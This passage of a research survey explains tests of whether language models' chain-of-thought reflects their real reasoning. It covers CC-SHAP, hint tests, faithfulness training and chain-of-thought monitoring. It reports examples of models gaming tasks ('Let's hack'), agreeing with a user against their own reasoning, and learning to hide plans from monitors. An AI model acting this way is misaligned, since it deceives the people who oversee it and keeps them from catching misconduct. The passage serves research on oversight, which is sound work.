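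### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which compares the inputs that influenced the answer with the inputs that influenced the explanation. It uses SHAP to give each input token j a contribution φⱼ to the answer, and divides by the total size of all the contributions:

rⱼ = φⱼ ÷ Σᵢ |φᵢ|.

It then does the same for every token of the explanation and averages the results, which gives one list of contributions for the answer and another for the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In this invented example, a model follows a professor's opinion:

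| | Professor's opinion | Facts in the question | Other words | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| Explanation 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Explanation 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.26 |

CC-SHAP needs no specially edited inputs and gives a score instead of a verdict. It also varied much less between repeated runs than the other tests. It takes about four minutes per example.

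But the argument applies to it too, and Parcalabescu and Frank don't claim otherwise. They call it a measure of self-consistency that comes a step closer to the model's inner workings. SHAP only compares the model's outputs on altered inputs and never examines its activations.

CC-SHAP also does not take into account what the explanation means. Suppose Explanation 1 argues that the Hohokam built the temple mounds and never mentions the professor, whose opinion led the model both to choose the Hohokam and to argue for them. The two lists would match, so CC-SHAP would give a high score to the kind of rationalisation that the hint test is designed to detect.

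### Models whose reasons are known

Faithfulness tests are hard to check because researchers rarely have an explanation that they already know to be faithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tried to create such explanations by editing what a language model treats as true. They produced two versions of the model that give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version should answer "No" because it treats her as a researcher, and the other because it treats her as a lawyer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

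A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava measured how often this happened, so guessing would give 0.5. These are some of their results for tests of chain-of-thought on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Test | Facts: Qwen | Facts: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma | Several steps: Qwen | Several steps: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
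| Cut the text short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Add a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Reword it | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

On simple facts, replacing the text with dots picked out the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen but only 28% of the time for Gemma, so reversing the test's choices would have worked better for Gemma. Rewording was the most reliable test. It scored above 0.5 in all eight combinations of model and task, but never above 0.61, and only five of the eight results were statistically significant. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, no test did significantly better than guessing.

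The word-insertion test scored 0.000 throughout, but this score exaggerates its weakness. The test only passes or fails each explanation, so faithful and unfaithful ones often get the same result, and a tie counts as a miss. The text-editing tests had the same problem when they gave only pass-or-fail results. For Qwen on simple facts, cutting the text short scored 0.030 when the test recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.752 when it recorded how far the model's confidence moved.

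The known reasons are also less certain than they sound. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited a model by putting the new fact in its prompt, not by changing its parameters, and they wrote the explanations themselves. To check the edits, they measured whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to each model than the unfaithful one. On a fourth task, which used analogies between capital cities, this was true for fewer than half of the pairs. The edits had apparently failed on that task, so CC-SHAP's best score, 0.939 for Gemma, means little.

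These problems make it hard to rank the tests, but they don't account for the tests' poor results. The edits worked nearly every time for simple facts, but most tests still performed close to chance on those facts for at least one model. Four of the tests also showed no consistent improvement on versions of Qwen with up to 72 billion parameters.

### When two measures disagree

When a model's actual reasons are unknown, researchers can still check whether two measures of faithfulness agree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* applied two such measures to language models' explanations of their own answers. One checks whether editing an explanation to support a different answer leads the model to give that answer. The other averages three scores, including whether the model can use an explanation to answer questions about it. On average, the two measures disagreed on about half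 of the explanations.

That figure is hard to interpret because the second measure labels the top-scoring quarter of explanations in each dataset faithful and the rest unfaithful, however high or low the scores are. If the first measure labels three quarters faithful, the two must conflict on at least half of the explanations, even if both rank the explanations in the same order. Two unrelated measures would also conflict on half of the explanations if the first labelled half of them faithful and the second a quarter.

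The team's use of the explanations as worked examples in prompts gives better evidence that the two measures disagree. On school maths problems, Mistral-7B was 48.7% accurate with randomly chosen explanations. Using the explanations rated most faithful by the averaged score lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, while using those rated most faithful by the editing check lowered it by 40.5 points. The two measures must have selected quite different explanations, but a drop in accuracy doesn't show which selection was less faithful.

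Jia and colleagues used how often two models acknowledged a hint as an outside standard for their measures. Their KL measure of whether the answer needs the text ranked the models in the opposite order from that standard. They also found that their KL measure of the direct path from question to answer depended strongly on how certain the model was. This can happen because the same drop in probability can produce a larger KL when the model is more certain. If blocking a path lowers the probability of one of two answers by nine percentage points, KL is 0.071 for a drop from 0.99 to 0.90 and 0.016 for a drop from 0.55 to 0.46.

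The outside standard is itself a faithfulness test. Four language models judged whether each text acknowledged the hint, so the comparison is only as reliable as their judgements.

### The choice of judge

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examines how much that judgement matters. Young took the 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me* in which a cue had changed a model's answer and judged the texts in three ways. A search for 38 word patterns found a mention of the cue in 74.4% of cases. When three language models also voted on the cases the search had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to decide whether the cue served as a reason for the answer, judged that it did in 69.7%.

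| Cue | Search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer from an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

In 883 texts, only the search and vote found an acknowledgement of the professor's opinion, and in two, only Claude did. Most of the disagreement is therefore about texts that mention the professor without clearly giving the opinion as a reason.

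This changes one of the findings from *Lie to Me*, which used Claude's judgements and found that models seemed especially reluctant to acknowledge social pressure. By search and vote, the professor's opinion is the cue they mention most. The ranking of models changes too. Qwen3.5-27B comes first by search and vote, with 98.9%, and seventh by Claude's judgements, with 68.3%.

Young doesn't claim that any of the three judges is right and recommends reporting results from several. The suitable choice depends on the study's question. Counting every mention is enough to test whether a reader could have learned of the cue, but testing whether the text gives the model's reason requires the stricter standard, and people should check a sample of those judgements.

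### Training a model to pass

If a test can score explanations, developers can train models to score well on it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this in three steps:

1. A model answers a question with a cue in the prompt, and the same question without the cue.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain-of-thought from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
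3. Training rewards texts that lead to a correct prediction. If a text misled the simulator, the first model rewrites it to state the cue's influence and learns from the new version.

The training doesn't discourage the model from following cues. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. Before the training, the model noted the user's opinion but justified agreeing with it by calling the offence minor. Afterwards, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still agreed.

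On the sentence-pair task, training raised the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. A model that had merely learned to attribute every answer to a cue would have caused many more false alarms. Training also helped with cues that were not used in training.

The improvement was limited. The cues used in training all favoured a particular answer. Hase and Potts also trained a model on cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. The simulator's score, which combines detections and false alarms, rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour. When the second question was a related one, rather than the same question without a cue, predictions improved by about two percentage points. On two of the four datasets, this was because the model's answers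 had become easier to predict, not because its text had become more informative. The gains from training on one kind of question pair didn't carry over to the other.

After such training, the hint test is no longer an independent check on that model. A high mention rate shows that the training worked for similar cues, but an auditor who took it as a sign of general honesty would be wrong about the code comments.

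Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, want to extend this approach to many kinds of behaviour. They define a function φ that compares a model's responses to related inputs and is 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training would then maximise

ordinary objective + λ × average of φ,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. For chain-of-thought, the trainer changes whatever the text called decisive and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Pres and colleagues argue that this is practical because judging whether two responses are consistent is easier than writing consistent ones.

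A model can become consistent in more than one way. Suppose X-ray classifier A had explanations that always cited the opacity. Training could change the explanations to cite the tag, or change the classifier to rely on the opacity, and either would make the explanations faithful. But training could also produce explanations so vague that no experiment could contradict them. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model might avoid contradictions by becoming overly cautious, so they propose keeping the ordinary objective. They also cite a 2026 study in which consistency training made some experimental models more likely to agree with users.

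Parcalabescu and Frank's objection also applies here. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of addition is already consistent with its sums, so this kind of training would not penalize it.

### Monitorability

Some readers of a chain-of-thought don't need a full account of the computation. A company running an AI agent may only want to know whether the agent is about to falsify a test result. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict such behavior from the reasoning text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the text can be a valuable safety layer even if it doesn't fully represent the reasoning. Models that exploit flaws in their tasks have written phrases such as "Let's hack", and an automated monitor can flag these even if the text leaves out other parts of the reasoning.

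Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reveal its plans. It may be unable to do a hard task without writing out its reasoning, or it may tend to write it out even when it doesn't have to. The tendency is less dependable, because training could remove it. Most faithfulness tests use simple questions and don't separate the two reasons, so a good result is weak evidence of how faithful the model's written reasoning will be on a long, difficult task.

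METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether a chain-of-thought contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the chain-of-thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, not as a model's account of itself. In its version of the hint test, METR found only three plausibly unfaithful cases out of 21,272. Its prompt was written to make models use the hints more often, which may also have made the models more likely to mention them, so the result isn't comparable with the 25% mention rate Anthropic reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

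Guan and colleagues published a broad set of monitorability tests in 2025. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three kinds:

- **Intervention:** The experimenter changes the input, checks that the model's behaviour changes, and measures whether a monitor can infer this from the text.
- **Process:** The model solves a problem that has a known set of possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the route it took.
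- **Outcome property:** The output has a known property, such as being harmful, and the monitor looks for evidence of it in the reasoning.

The main score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, is called g-mean²:

g-mean² = share of real cases flagged × share of other cases cleared.

A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the others.

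These tests also account for random changes in the answer, which complicate the hint test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sampled 30 responses with each intervention and 30 without, and kept only the interventions that clearly had an effect. It then scored the monitor on a separate set of responses, because the first set would favour interventions whose effects had looked large by chance.

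A text can be monitorable without being faithful. If a model wrote "I checked the source carefully" whenever it had invented a source, and only then, the sentence would always be false, but a monitor could use it to detect every invented source. A faithful text can also be hard to monitor, for instance if the monitor can't follow it.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways that monitoring can fail. The text may lack the information, it may contain the information in an unreadable form, or the monitor may misjudge a clear text. The first is the most serious, because a better monitor can't recover information that isn't there. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy-to-run check in which a language model scores a text's legibility and its coverage of the reasoning. The legibility score seems reasonable, but a model that judges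 coverage by reading the text can't detect what the text left out any more than a person can.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training can improve monitorability, both in models where it had declined and in others, with some improvement in faithfulness. The reward depends on how well the text predicts the model's behaviour, unlike penalising suspicious text, which can teach a model to hide its plans. It isn't yet clear whether the gains survive further training or attempts at evasion.

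### Which property each use needs

| Use | What the explanation needs | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one answer | A sound argument that the reader can verify | The facts of the case |
| Flagging misconduct by an AI agent | Monitorability for that kind of misconduct | Rates of detections and false alarms on realistic tasks |
| Telling applicants why a lender refused them | Faithfulness about the inputs, and completeness about the main reasons | The model's decisions on altered applications |
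| Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects | Faithfulness on cues that nobody planted | Searches of ordinary cases, with changes to the input to confirm what they find |
| Describing how a model reasons | Faithfulness about the internal steps | Interventions on activations |

A lender can't rely on monitorability alone. A text that lets an observer predict refusals accurately might still give applicants the wrong reasons, and they could spend months correcting something that had no effect on the decision. A misconduct monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful if, as Korbak and colleagues note, the developer can easily ask the model for another response.

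The same monitor is much less useful for showing that a model is safe. Korbak and colleagues warn that if a model can do harm without writing out its reasoning, a harmless-looking chain-of-thought is not strong evidence that its behaviour is harmless.
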